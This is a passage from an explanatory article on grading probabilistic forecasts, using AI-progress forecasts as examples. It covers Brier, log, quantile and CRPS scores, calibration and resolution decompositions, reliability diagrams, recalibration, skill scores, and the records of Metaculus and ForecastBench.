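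The log score directly measures how little evidence there is. Adding log scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities that the forecasts gave to what happened. The product is 0.117 for the median forecasts and 0.125 for the constant 50%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the ratio of two such products is a Bayes factor, the factor by which the evidence should change someone's odds between two sets of forecasts. Here it is 1.07 in favour of the constant 50%, so someone who began with even odds should now think there is about a 52% chance that the 50% forecasts were the better ones.

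The comparison also depends on how the organisers settled the disputed questions. If they had read the persuasion question literally and settled it "no", the median forecast of 40% would have scored 0.16. The four questions would then have averaged a Brier score of 0.233 and a log score of 0.664, both better than a constant forecast of 50%. If they had instead voided the question about chemical and biological risks, as they at first expected to, the two remaining forecasts would have averaged a Brier score of 0.141.

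These scores are for the group's median forecast, and a typical respondent may have done worse. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 30% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25. The midpoint of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16. A grader comparing an individual with a group should say whether the group's score is the average of its members' scores or the score of their combined forecast.

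### The price of a confident miss

The Brier and log scores differ most when someone gives a very low probability to an event that then happens.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1.000 | infinite |

When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance has a Brier score about a fifth higher than one who said 10%, but a log score 70% higher. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the maths olympiad, and specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system later did so. The Brier scores are 0.955 for the superforecasters and 0.835 for the specialists, so both groups look badly wrong. The log scores are 3.77 and 2.45, a wider gap, because the specialists had given the event almost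 four times the probability.

The main argument for the log score is that the difference between 2% and 0.1% can matter a great deal but barely changes the Brier score. Metaculus chose the log score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences and considers the log score more sensitive at probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Many of the AI outcomes that worry people most have probabilities in those ranges.

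The main argument for the Brier score is that no single question can ruin a forecaster's record. Under the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the result by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. One miss at 100% makes the average loss infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the loss at 6.9. That equals the loss from ten forecasts of 50%, while the largest possible Brier loss equals that from only four. How AI questions resolved is often disputed, so a grader might give the maximum log loss to a forecaster who was actually right.

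A grader can also choose a scoring rule by considering the decisions the forecasts are meant to inform. Suppose a safety team will add a safeguard if the chance of some harm is above a threshold. The threshold might be 1% if the safeguard is cheap and the harm severe, or 50% if the safeguard is expensive and the harm mild. A forecast causes a loss when it leads the team to act needlessly or to do nothing when it should have acted. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score amounts to adding up these losses over all thresholds with equal weight. The log score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The log score therefore suits people who would act on small risks, while the Brier score suits those whose thresholds are near 50%.

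Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For example, if a type of event happens one time in twenty, a forecaster who always says 0.5% will in the long run have a better Brier score than one who always says 15% (0.050 against 0.058), but a worse log score (0.270 against 0.249). A grader who picks the rule after seeing the results can therefore pick the winner. It is safer to choose the rule in advance, and publishing the other score as well takes almost no extra work. If the rankings differ, readers can look for the extreme forecasts that caused the difference.

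### Ranges and other forecasts of quantities

Cybench is a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected the best AI score on it at the end of the year to be 62%, and the actual score was 82%. A grader who has only this median can score the forecast by its absolute error, which is 20 percentage points.

Absolute error is a sound measure here, although it fails for probabilities. Forecasters minimise their expected absolute error by stating their median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. On a yes/no question the outcome is either 1 or 0, so the median is also 1 or 0 (unless the chance is exactly 50%), and forecasters can lower their expected absolute error by stating a more extreme probability than they believe.

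A range needs a score for its ends. A forecaster's 90% quantile is the value they think the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. For a quantile at level τ, with forecast r and outcome y, the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, is

τ(y − r) if y is at least r, and (1 − τ)(r − y) if y is below r.

For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each point the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each point it is too high. Raising the forecast slightly lowers the penalty by 0.9 per point if the outcome is above it and raises the penalty by 0.1 per point if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the forecast as above it, which is the definition of the 90% quantile. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting the quantile they actually believe.

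Suppose two people forecast a benchmark score that turns out to be 82. Both give a median of 62, and one gives a wider 80% range. These forecasts are invented, but the median and outcome match those for Cybench.

| Quantile | Narrow forecast | Loss | Wide forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 3.7 | 35 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 62 | 10.0 | 62 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 78 | 3.6 | 88 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 5.77 | | 5.10 |

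The wide forecast does better because its range contains the outcome. If the outcome had been 70, both ranges would have contained it, and the narrow forecast would have had the lower average loss, 2.43 against 3.10.

Gneiting and Raftery describe an equivalent way to score the range alone, called the interval score. For an 80% range, it is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The narrow range scores 33 + 40 = 73 and the wide one scores 53. Each score is ten times the sum of that range's losses for the 10% and 90% quantiles in the table.

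Counting how often ranges contain the outcome isn't enough to grade them, because a range from 0 to 100 always contains a percentage. Considering their average width as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Gneiting and Raftery compared several methods for making 95% ranges in a simulation with 100,000 forecasts. Two methods produced ranges that contained the outcome about 95% of the time, with average widths of 3.79 and 4.00. The method with narrower ranges on average had the worse interval score, 10.64 against 9.55, because its ranges were narrowest when the outcome was hardest to predict.

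If the forecaster gives a full probability distribution, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome being x or less. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Every value of x defines a yes/no question, such as "Will the score be at most 70?", and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these questions. It has the same units as the quantity itself. For a forecaster who names a single number with certainty, it equals the absolute error. It also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over every level from 0 to 1, so a few well-spaced quantiles give a rough idea of it.

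The log score works for quantities too, but it uses only the probability given to the value that occurred. Suppose benchmark scores are divided into five-point bands, the outcome is 82, and two forecasters each gave a 20% chance to the band from 80 to 85. The first put the other 80% on the band just below, and the second put it on the band from 0 to 5. Both have a log score of 1.61. The ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome falls below each boundary between bands. It is 0.64 for the first forecaster and 10.24 for the second, where lower is better.

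Metaculus considered replacing its log score with one that gives credit for near misses. Many people in its user survey found the lack of such credit counterintuitive, but many also found the alternative confusing for forecasts with two separate peaks. Opinion was fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score. For questions about benchmark scores, the CRPS or the quantile loss seems the better choice, since the difference between 80% and 82% rarely matters and may come from how the test was run.

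Graders can't simply average these scores over questions with different units. The median forecast in the survey missed by 0.03 on RE-Bench, where scores are around 1, and by 14.4 on AI companies' revenue in billions of dollars, so the revenue error would make up almost all of their average. Graders have to convert the errors to a common scale, and choosing that scale takes judgement. The revenue forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. A forecast of $44.8 billion would have been equally wrong in dollars. If the error were measured as a ratio, which may suit a quantity that multiplies each year, the equally wrong forecast would have been about $58 billion. Graders should fix the scale, like the scoring rule, before the outcomes are known.

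### Dates that have not arrived

Forecasts about when something will happen are distributions over dates, so a grader can use the same scores once the event has occurred. Grading them before then is harder. Leaving the question out until it settles produces the bias towards early events that Lehmann described. Treating the grading date as the date of the event is also wrong, because a 2024 forecast of an event in 2035 would appear nine years off in 2026, although nothing had yet contradicted it. Forecasters who expected this would improve their scores by moving all the probability they had put on later dates to the grading date.

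A fair grade for a date forecast uses only the part that covers dates already passed. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the event happens by date t. The grader can average the Brier scores of F(t) over past deadlines, such as the end of each year. If the event hasn't happened by the grading date t, the loss under the log score is −ln(1 − F(t)), where 1 − F(t) is the probability given to "not yet". When a date falls beyond the range a question allows, Metaculus similarly scores the probability outside the range as a yes/no forecast.

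*Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, a 2025 working paper, describes a general version of this method. The grader combines the outcomes that are not of interest into one and applies an ordinary strictly proper rule to the resulting distribution. When the forecast is of a date, all dates after the grading date become the single outcome "later". The honest forecast still scores best, but the grade does not depend on how the forecaster divided the probability among later dates. Two forecasts that agree up to the grading date get the same grade, even if one forecaster expects the event next year and the other expects it next century.

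Suppose two people made these invented forecasts at the start of 2024.

| Probability that the event happens by | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Late forecast | 5% | 15% | 30% |

If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2025, the late forecast scores much better than the early one on both rules. Its average Brier score over the two deadlines is 0.0125, compared with 0.29 for the early forecast, and its log score is 0.16, compared with 1.20.

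Now suppose the event happens during 2026. At the end of that year, the early forecast averages 0.197 over three deadlines and the late forecast 0.172, so the late forecast's lead has almost gone. The early forecast does better on the log score, with 1.61 against 1.90, because it gave a 20% chance to the event happening in 2026 and the late forecast gave 15%. One event can therefore overturn a provisional grade, even though the grade was correct for the deadlines that had passed.

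Once the event has happened, the answers for all later deadlines are also known. Scoring them straight away would bring back the bias towards early events, because the later deadlines would count only when the answer is yes. Metaculus has the same problem with yes/no questions that can settle early, where forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts towards the deadline. It removes this incentive by averaging scores over the question's whole planned lifetime and giving zero points for the time after it settles early.

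The scores for the deadlines within one date forecast are not independent. If the event comes late, a forecaster who expected it early will score badly on several deadlines in a row for the same reason. The grader should average the scores for each event before adding up a record, so that a date forecast with ten deadlines counts as one question.

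## Calibration and resolution

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score by making different mistakes. One might know which events are more likely but set every probability too low. Another might get the overall rate right but have no idea which events will happen. The first can improve by raising the probabilities, while the second has to learn more about the subject, so it helps to measure the two faults separately.

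The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard method in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It splits the average Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Murphy called the first term "reliability", which is confusing because a high value means that the probabilities are unreliable.

To calculate the terms, the grader puts all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Out of N forecasts, group k has nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, and a share fₖ of its events happen. The share of all N events that happen is the base rate, b. Then

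calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Calibration error and resolution are both computed by grouping forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, so it is high when the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups with very different outcomes. Resolution uses the stated probabilities only to form the groups, so a forecaster who says 10% for events that happen 90% of the time, and 90% for events that happen 10% of the time, has high resolution despite a very large calibration error.

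The uncertainty term of the Brier score depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same questions. It equals the Brier score of someone who forecasts the base rate every time, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen.

### Three forecasters and twenty questions

In a hypothetical example, three forecasters answer twenty questions, each about whether AI will gain a particular capability by the end of the year. Eleven of the capabilities arrive, so the base rate is 55% and the uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Forecaster A gives ten of the twenty an 80% chance, and eight of those arrive. A gives the other ten a 30% chance, and three arrive. B says 55% on every question. C sorts the questions as A does but says 60% and 10% instead of 80% and 30%.

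| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80% and 30%) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.1850 |
| B (55% throughout) | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| C (60% and 10%) | 0.0400 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.2250 |

A's two groups are each 25 percentage points from the base rate, which gives a resolution of 0.25² = 0.0625. C has the same groups and so the same resolution, but each of C's probabilities is 20 points too low, which gives a calibration error of 0.2² = 0.04.

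B is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't indicate which capability will come first. They would help someone estimate how many of the twenty to expect, but not decide which one to prepare for. C ranks the capabilities well but underestimates overall progress, predicting seven arrivals instead of eleven. C still has a better score than B, so good calibration alone is a poor reason to prefer a forecaster.

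The three forecasters also illustrate a simpler way to understand Murphy's formula, given in Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Replacing each of C's probabilities with how often the event happened when C gave that probability produces A's forecasts. This improves the score by 0.2250 − 0.1850 = 0.04, which is C's calibration error. The corrected forecasts also score better than B, who always states the base rate, by 0.2475 − 0.1850 = 0.0625, which is C's resolution.

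This version also works for other scoring rules because it uses only differences between scores. Bröcker had already proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that proper scores in general can be split this way. With the log score, A averages 0.556, B 0.688 and C 0.678, so C's calibration error is 0.123 and its resolution is 0.133. C's advantage over B almost disappears, mainly because the log score penalizes C more heavily for the three capabilities that arrived after it had given them 10%.

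A forecaster like C can finish last in a real tournament. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions about world affairs, using data from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. On Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, the system with the highest resolution, 0.607, also had the largest calibration error, 0.198, and the worst overall score. The winning system was best on neither measure, and the system with the smallest calibration error had the lowest resolution and came third.

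### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting each group of forecasts as a point, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Groups on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated. A's points are on it, at 30% and 80%, and so is B's single point, at 55%. Both of C's points are 20 percentage points above the diagonal, because the events happened more often than C forecast.

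Calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal. Resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by its number of forecasts, so a good diagram also shows that number.

Overconfident forecasters give probabilities that are too extreme. If 70% of their "90%" events happen and 30% of their "10%" events happen, their points form a line flatter than the diagonal. Underconfident forecasters stay too close to 50%, so their line is steeper. Their "60%" events might happen 80% of the time and their "40%" events 20% of the time.

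C is biased against progress, not underconfident across the board. Its 60% forecast was too cautious and its 10% forecast was too bold, so moving all of C's forecasts away from 50% would fix the first group and make the second worse. People who call AI forecasters "underconfident" often mean a bias like C's, so it is worth checking the data to see which error the forecasters made.

### How much is chance

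Even perfect probabilities rarely produce points exactly on the diagonal. If n independent events each have probability p, the standard deviation of their observed frequency is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For ten forecasts at 80%, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is √(0.16/10) = 0.126, or about 13 percentage points. The chance that exactly eight of the ten events happen is only 30%. The chance of six or fewer is 12%, and the chance of all ten is 11%. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points would take 64 forecasts at 80%. The review of the 2022 tournament had only 38 settled questions across all probabilities.

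A's perfect result therefore involves some luck. Even if 80% and 30% were exactly the right probabilities, A's calibration error would be zero only about 8% of the time. Chance alone would make it 0.0185 on average, which is nearly half of C's calibration error.

Small samples tend to make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are, because chance on average increases the squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, confirm that the standard formula overestimates calibration error and underestimates uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. They propose a correction that reduces these biases but show that no correction can remove them completely.

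Graders can show the role of chance on a reliability diagram with consistency bars, which Bröcker and Smith introduced in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* (2007). The grader assumes that the stated probabilities are right, simulates the outcomes many times, and for each point draws a bar covering the range where, say, 90% of the simulated frequencies fall. A point outside its bar is evidence of poor calibration.

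Both of C's points are just inside their bars. For ten forecasts at 60%, the bar runs from 30% to 80%, and C's observed frequency is 80%. For ten at 10%, the bar runs from 0% to 30%, and C's observed frequency is 30%. A careful grader would not conclude from either point alone that C is biased.

Together they are more persuasive, because both are at the top of their bars. A steady bias is easier to detect than a complicated pattern of errors, because every question provides evidence about it. C's probabilities imply seven arrivals, but eleven happened. If C's probabilities were right and the questions were independent, eleven or more would arrive only about 3% of the time. But AI capabilities often arrive together, so a surplus of four is less surprising than this calculation suggests.

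### The choice of bins

The formula works well for A, B and C because they use only one or two different probabilities. Most forecasters use many, and an aggregate forecast on Metaculus can take almost any value. If no two forecasts are the same, each group contains only one question, and its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%.

This leads to absurd results. If B had said 54.1%, 54.2%, 54.3% and so on instead of 55% every time, it would have had no more information than before, but the formula would have given it a resolution of 0.2475, the highest possible on these questions, and a calibration error of about the same size.

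Graders usually avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 50% to 60%, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. The result then depends on the choice of bins. Another invented set of twenty questions has five forecasts at each of four probabilities.

| Stated probability | Events that happened |
|---|---|
| 55% | 4 of 5 |
| 65% | 2 of 5 |
| 75% | 5 of 5 |
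| 85% | 3 of 5 |

The Brier score is 0.2225 and the uncertainty is 0.21, however the grader draws the bins. The other two terms change a great deal.

| Bins | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0 | 0 |
| 50–70% and 70–90% | 0 | 0.010 |
| 50–60%, 60–80% and 80–90% | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| A separate bin for each probability | 0.063 | 0.050 |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated when the forecasts are grouped into two bins, but has a larger calibration error than C when they are grouped into four. Someone who wanted a particular result could probably find bins that produce it, and *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that analysts can distort their results this way without meaning to.

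Wide bins also stop the three terms from adding up to the Brier score. With two bins they give 0.20, less than the true score of 0.2225. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) attributes the gap to differences between forecasts within a bin, which the three terms ignore. In the paper's data on 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the three terms gave a score up to 25% too high with few bins. Calibration error and resolution both tended to rise with the number of bins.

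In small samples, a reliability diagram depends heavily on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different. Most people who make predictions about AI have fewer than 92 forecasts on record.

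Their solution is to derive the bins from the data, assuming that events with higher forecasts should not happen less often. The grader lists the forecasts in order and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecast has the lower frequency. In the example above, events forecast at 55% happened 80% of the time, but those forecast at 65% happened only 40% of the time, so the two groups merge into one with a frequency of 60%. The groups at 75% and 85% merge into one with a frequency of 80%. The merging stops there because the frequencies now rise with the forecasts.

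Replacing the forecasts with these two frequencies improves the Brier score from 0.2225 to 0.20. The calibration error is therefore 0.0225 and the resolution is 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01, and the terms add up exactly. With this method the grader doesn't have to choose bins, but it can't remove the noise in twenty outcomes. Like consistency bars, the uncertainty bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues draw around their diagrams assume that the questions are independent or at least interchangeable.

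### Correcting a steady bias

C's error is easy to correct once someone notices it, because adding 20 points to each of C's forecasts turns them into A's. No such adjustment can help B, whose twenty forecasts are all 55%, because any rule would change them all in the same way. Zhu and Ebert write in their guide to checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can fix calibration but can't improve resolution.

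Multiplying the odds is better than adding a fixed number of points, which would turn a forecast of 90% into 110%. Tripling the odds changes C's 60% into 82% and its 10% into 25%, both close to the observed frequencies, and would change a forecast of 90% into 96%. C's Brier score would fall from 0.225 to 0.186.

That improvement is measured on questions whose answers are already known, and a correction fitted to known answers nearly always seems to work. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that the merging method described above, for example, finds the correction with the lowest Brier score on the data it was fitted to, among corrections that never reverse the order of two forecasts. Bröcker warns in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that the usual calculation overestimates how good a score recalibration could achieve.

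The size of this illusion can be calculated for a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives the same forecasts as A. If a grader replaces the 80% and 30% with the frequencies observed in the first twenty questions, the score on those questions will seem to improve by 0.0185 on average. Using the same replacements on the next twenty questions will make the score worse by 0.0185 on average, because the grader has fitted the forecasts to chance variation.

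For Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues scored the raw forecasts from the European weather centre's ensemble, which runs its model many times with small variations. They also scored a statistically corrected version of those forecasts and the forecasts of a separate statistical model.

| Rain forecast for Niamey | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
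| Corrected ensemble | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Separate statistical model | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

The uncertainty was 0.244, so the raw forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, although they contained information about which days would be wet. The correction removed most of the calibration error but also some of the resolution. A perfect correction made with hindsight would have scored 0.244 − 0.044 = 0.200. The statistical model was about as well calibrated as the corrected ensemble, and nearly all of its lead came from better resolution.

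A weather model makes similar errors day after day, so correcting for them has a good chance of working. AI forecasters answer fewer questions, and the subject changes faster. C's average forecast was 20 points too low, but with twenty independent questions the standard error of that figure is 9 or 10 points, so the real bias could be a few points or nearly 40. A cautious user would apply part of the correction and check it on questions not used to estimate the bias.

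The cause of the bias also has to persist. If C habitually assumes that technical obstacles take years to overcome, next year's forecasts will probably be too low as well. But if the forecasts were too low because one unexpected method led to several of the arrivals, there may be nothing to correct next time. C may also have seen last year's results and already raised the new forecasts, in which case the correction would adjust for the same bias twice.

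Forecasts of AI progress from different years show how uncertain it is to correct one set of forecasts using the errors in another. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on several benchmarks. Raising the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey about 2025 for that reason would have improved the one for Cybench, which was 20 points too low. An increase of more than a point or two would have made the FrontierMath forecast less accurate, because it was already almost exactly right. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison isn't a proper test, but people often apply a correction from one group of forecasters to another in this way.

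### Easy questions, opposite errors and single forecasts

A forecaster can get a low calibration error and a low Brier score by picking easy questions. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance to each of forty near-certain events, such as a leading AI company releasing a new model within the year, and 38 of them happen. The calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.0475. Resolution is also zero, because every forecast is the same. A grader can tell from the low uncertainty term, also 0.0475, that there was little to predict.

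The warning disappears if the forecaster rewords half the questions to ask whether the event will *fail* to happen. The forecaster now has 20 forecasts at 95%, of which 19 come true, and 20 at 5%, of which one comes true. The Brier score is still 0.0475, but uncertainty has risen to 0.25 and resolution to 0.2025. The higher resolution makes the forecaster look very discerning, even though they know no more than before.

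Murphy designed his terms for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, where "yes" always means the same thing and the base rate reflects the climate. In a mixed set of questions, the base rate depends on how the questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by randomly shuffling the order of the possible answers many times and averaging the results. The averages no longer depend on the wording, but the base rate becomes artificial, close to 50% for yes/no questions.

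They also discuss coding each answer by whether the status quo survived, which suits many questions about AI. If "yes" always means more progress, a bias like C's shows up as a shift in one direction. But if half the questions ask whether progress will fall short, C's forecasts will be too high on some questions and too low on others, and the diagram may hide the bias.

Neither method adjusts for easy questions. To do that, the grader needs to compare the forecasts with a prediction that is harder to beat than the base rate. Siegert illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperatures, which rose over the period he studied. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the average over all years, but 0.043 when measured against a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature. AI benchmark scores have risen too, so much of a forecaster's apparent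 resolution may come from knowing that scores usually go up.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall because two errors cancel. Say someone gives a 60% chance to each of ten predictions about benchmarks, of which eight come true, and to each of ten about AI's effects on society, of which four come true. Twelve of the twenty predictions came true, or 60%, so the overall calibration error is zero. Within each topic it is 0.04, because the forecaster was 20 points too low on benchmarks and 20 points too high on social effects. The pooled forecasts for 2025 erred in opposite directions on revenue and public concern.

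In the combined figures, this fault appears as missing resolution. Forecasts of 80% and 40% would have had a resolution of 0.04 and improved the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20. A correction based only on the stated probability would leave every 60% forecast unchanged. A correction for each topic would help if the difference is real, but with ten questions at 60%, the share that come true has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a gap of 20 could easily be chance. A grader who splits the record into enough topics will find some where the forecaster looks biased, so the grader should choose the topics before seeing the outcomes.

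A single forecast has no calibration. The survey's forecast was 30% that OpenAI's rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise, and the rating rose. For that forecast alone, Murphy's formula gives an observed frequency of 100%, no resolution, no uncertainty and a calibration error of 0.49, which is the whole Brier score. The survey's other two settled questions were also about OpenAI's ratings, and those ratings rose too. With all three forecasts included, the whole score is still calibration error, but three forecasts can't show whether anyone is well calibrated.

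A grader would need other forecasts to judge whether the 30% was badly calibrated. These could be the same respondents' other forecasts near 30%, or other people's forecasts about how companies rate their own models. The two sets might give different answers, and the outcome of this one question can't show which set to use.

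## What a score shows about skill

A Brier score of 0.2 is poor on questions with obvious answers and excellent on questions that nobody can predict well. To judge it, a grader needs to know what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. A skill score compares the forecaster with that rule, the baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

For scores where lower is better, such as the Brier score and the CRPS, a perfect forecaster has a skill score of 100%. Matching the baseline gives 0%, and doing worse gives a negative number.

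### Metaculus' record on AI

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its settled AI questions in reply to a claim that its yes/no forecasts about AI were "near chance". It graded two combined forecasts on 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions about quantities and dates. The community forecast is a median that accounts for when people forecast. The platform's weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, because averaging tends to make forecasts too cautious.

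| Questions and forecast | Score | Baseline | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Brier), community | 0.207 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Yes/no (Brier), weighted | 0.182 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Quantities and dates (CRPS), community | 0.096 | 0.172 | 44% |
| Quantities and dates (CRPS), weighted | 0.103 | 0.172 | 40% |

The baseline for yes/no questions is a constant forecast of 50%. For quantities and dates, it is a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the allowed range. The "near chance" claim was based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a smaller subset of the questions, which is a skill score of 5%.

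These figures cover only questions that had settled by 2023. Readers who want a current figure can filter Metaculus' track-record page for AI questions. The AI Digest survey's three median forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings are more recent. Their skill score against a constant 50% is −3%, but three questions are far too few to compare with the earlier 64.

Always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat if most questions have the same answer. About 70% of the questions in Metaculus' main feed resolve "no", so always saying 30% would give a Brier score of 0.21 on those questions. Measured against 0.21, the community's skill score on AI falls from 17% to about 1%, and the weighted forecast's falls from 27% to 13%. The 0.21 baseline may be too harsh, because the 70% covers all topics and the share could be different for the 64 AI questions. Still, the choice of baseline can matter more than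 the difference between the two forecasts.

For quantities, the baseline depends on how wide a range the question writer allowed. Suppose someone is certain that a company's revenue will be $60 billion, and it turns out to be $70 billion. If the question allowed answers from $0 to $100 billion, the skill score is 19%. If it allowed answers up to $1,000 billion, the same forecast gets 96%, because the baseline forecaster has put most of the probability on revenues far above $70 billion. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on quantities than on yes/no questions, but some of that lead may come from ranges that were too wide.

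Metaculus also simulated how much luck could have affected the yes/no result. If the community's probabilities had been exactly right, its Brier score would have been worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The record is therefore consistent with good calibration, but also with moderately bad calibration.

A fairer test of the "near chance" claim is how often an ignorant forecaster would do as well. Suppose every forecast was either 29% or 71%, which would give a well-calibrated forecaster a Brier score of about 0.207. If the outcomes were really coin tosses, these forecasts would score 0.294 on average, and would score 0.207 or lower less than once in a thousand attempts. So the community very probably knew something. Both calculations assume that the questions resolved independently, which is doubtful when they all concern AI.

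### Problems with dividing by a baseline

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, warns against using skill scores to compare forecasters who answered different questions. A forecaster who always states the base rate has a Brier score of 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the Brier score in either town, but it lowers the skill score by 4 points in the first and 11 in the second. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events had different frequencies.

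Dividing can also make a proper score improper. For example, a grader might divide the forecaster's Brier score each day by the score of a baseline forecast that is always 10%. The baseline's score is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't, so an error on a dry day counts 81 times as much as the same error on a wet one. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain then gets the best expected score by forecasting 0.5%. Dividing by a fixed number such as 0.25 keeps the score proper. If the baseline's score depends on the outcome, subtracting it is safer than dividing by it, because the forecaster can't affect the number subtracted.

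### Comparing people who answered different questions

Few public platforms can insist that everyone forecasts the same questions at the same time, and a ranking that ignores the differences can mislead.

In Metaculus' Spring 2026 Cup, a forecasting bot based on a Claude model ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered at least that many. The overall ranking largely rewards answering many questions, so the ranking among the 54, which puts the bot below the middle, is a better measure of how good its forecasts were.

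*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests treating anyone who skips a question as if they had given the community's median forecast. This prevents people from improving their average by answering only the easy questions. But people who skip most questions will score about as well as the community median, so the grader should also publish how many questions each person answered.

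Another method is to estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores for it. If Ana averages 0.10 on questions where a typical forecaster would average 0.12, and Ben averages 0.18 on questions where the same forecaster would average 0.24, Ben has the better adjusted score despite his worse raw score. He improved on the typical forecaster by 0.06, while Ana did so by only 0.02.

ForecastBench, a test of how well language models predict real events, adjusts scores for question difficulty. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it as a set of 1,000 regularly updated questions whose answers nobody yet knew. New models keep joining, so most pairs of forecasters have few questions in common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe how they estimate difficulty in *How well can large language models predict the future*. For questions from prediction markets,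 they use the Brier score of the market's own forecast. For questions generated from databases, they fit a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a number for the question and a number for the forecaster. If Ana and Ben never answered the same question but both shared questions with Carla, the model can compare them through her scores.

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Relative to a constant forecast of 50%, those are skill scores of 68% and 60%. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so they had no questions in common and could be compared only through other models. Bastani and colleagues mention this among the limitations.

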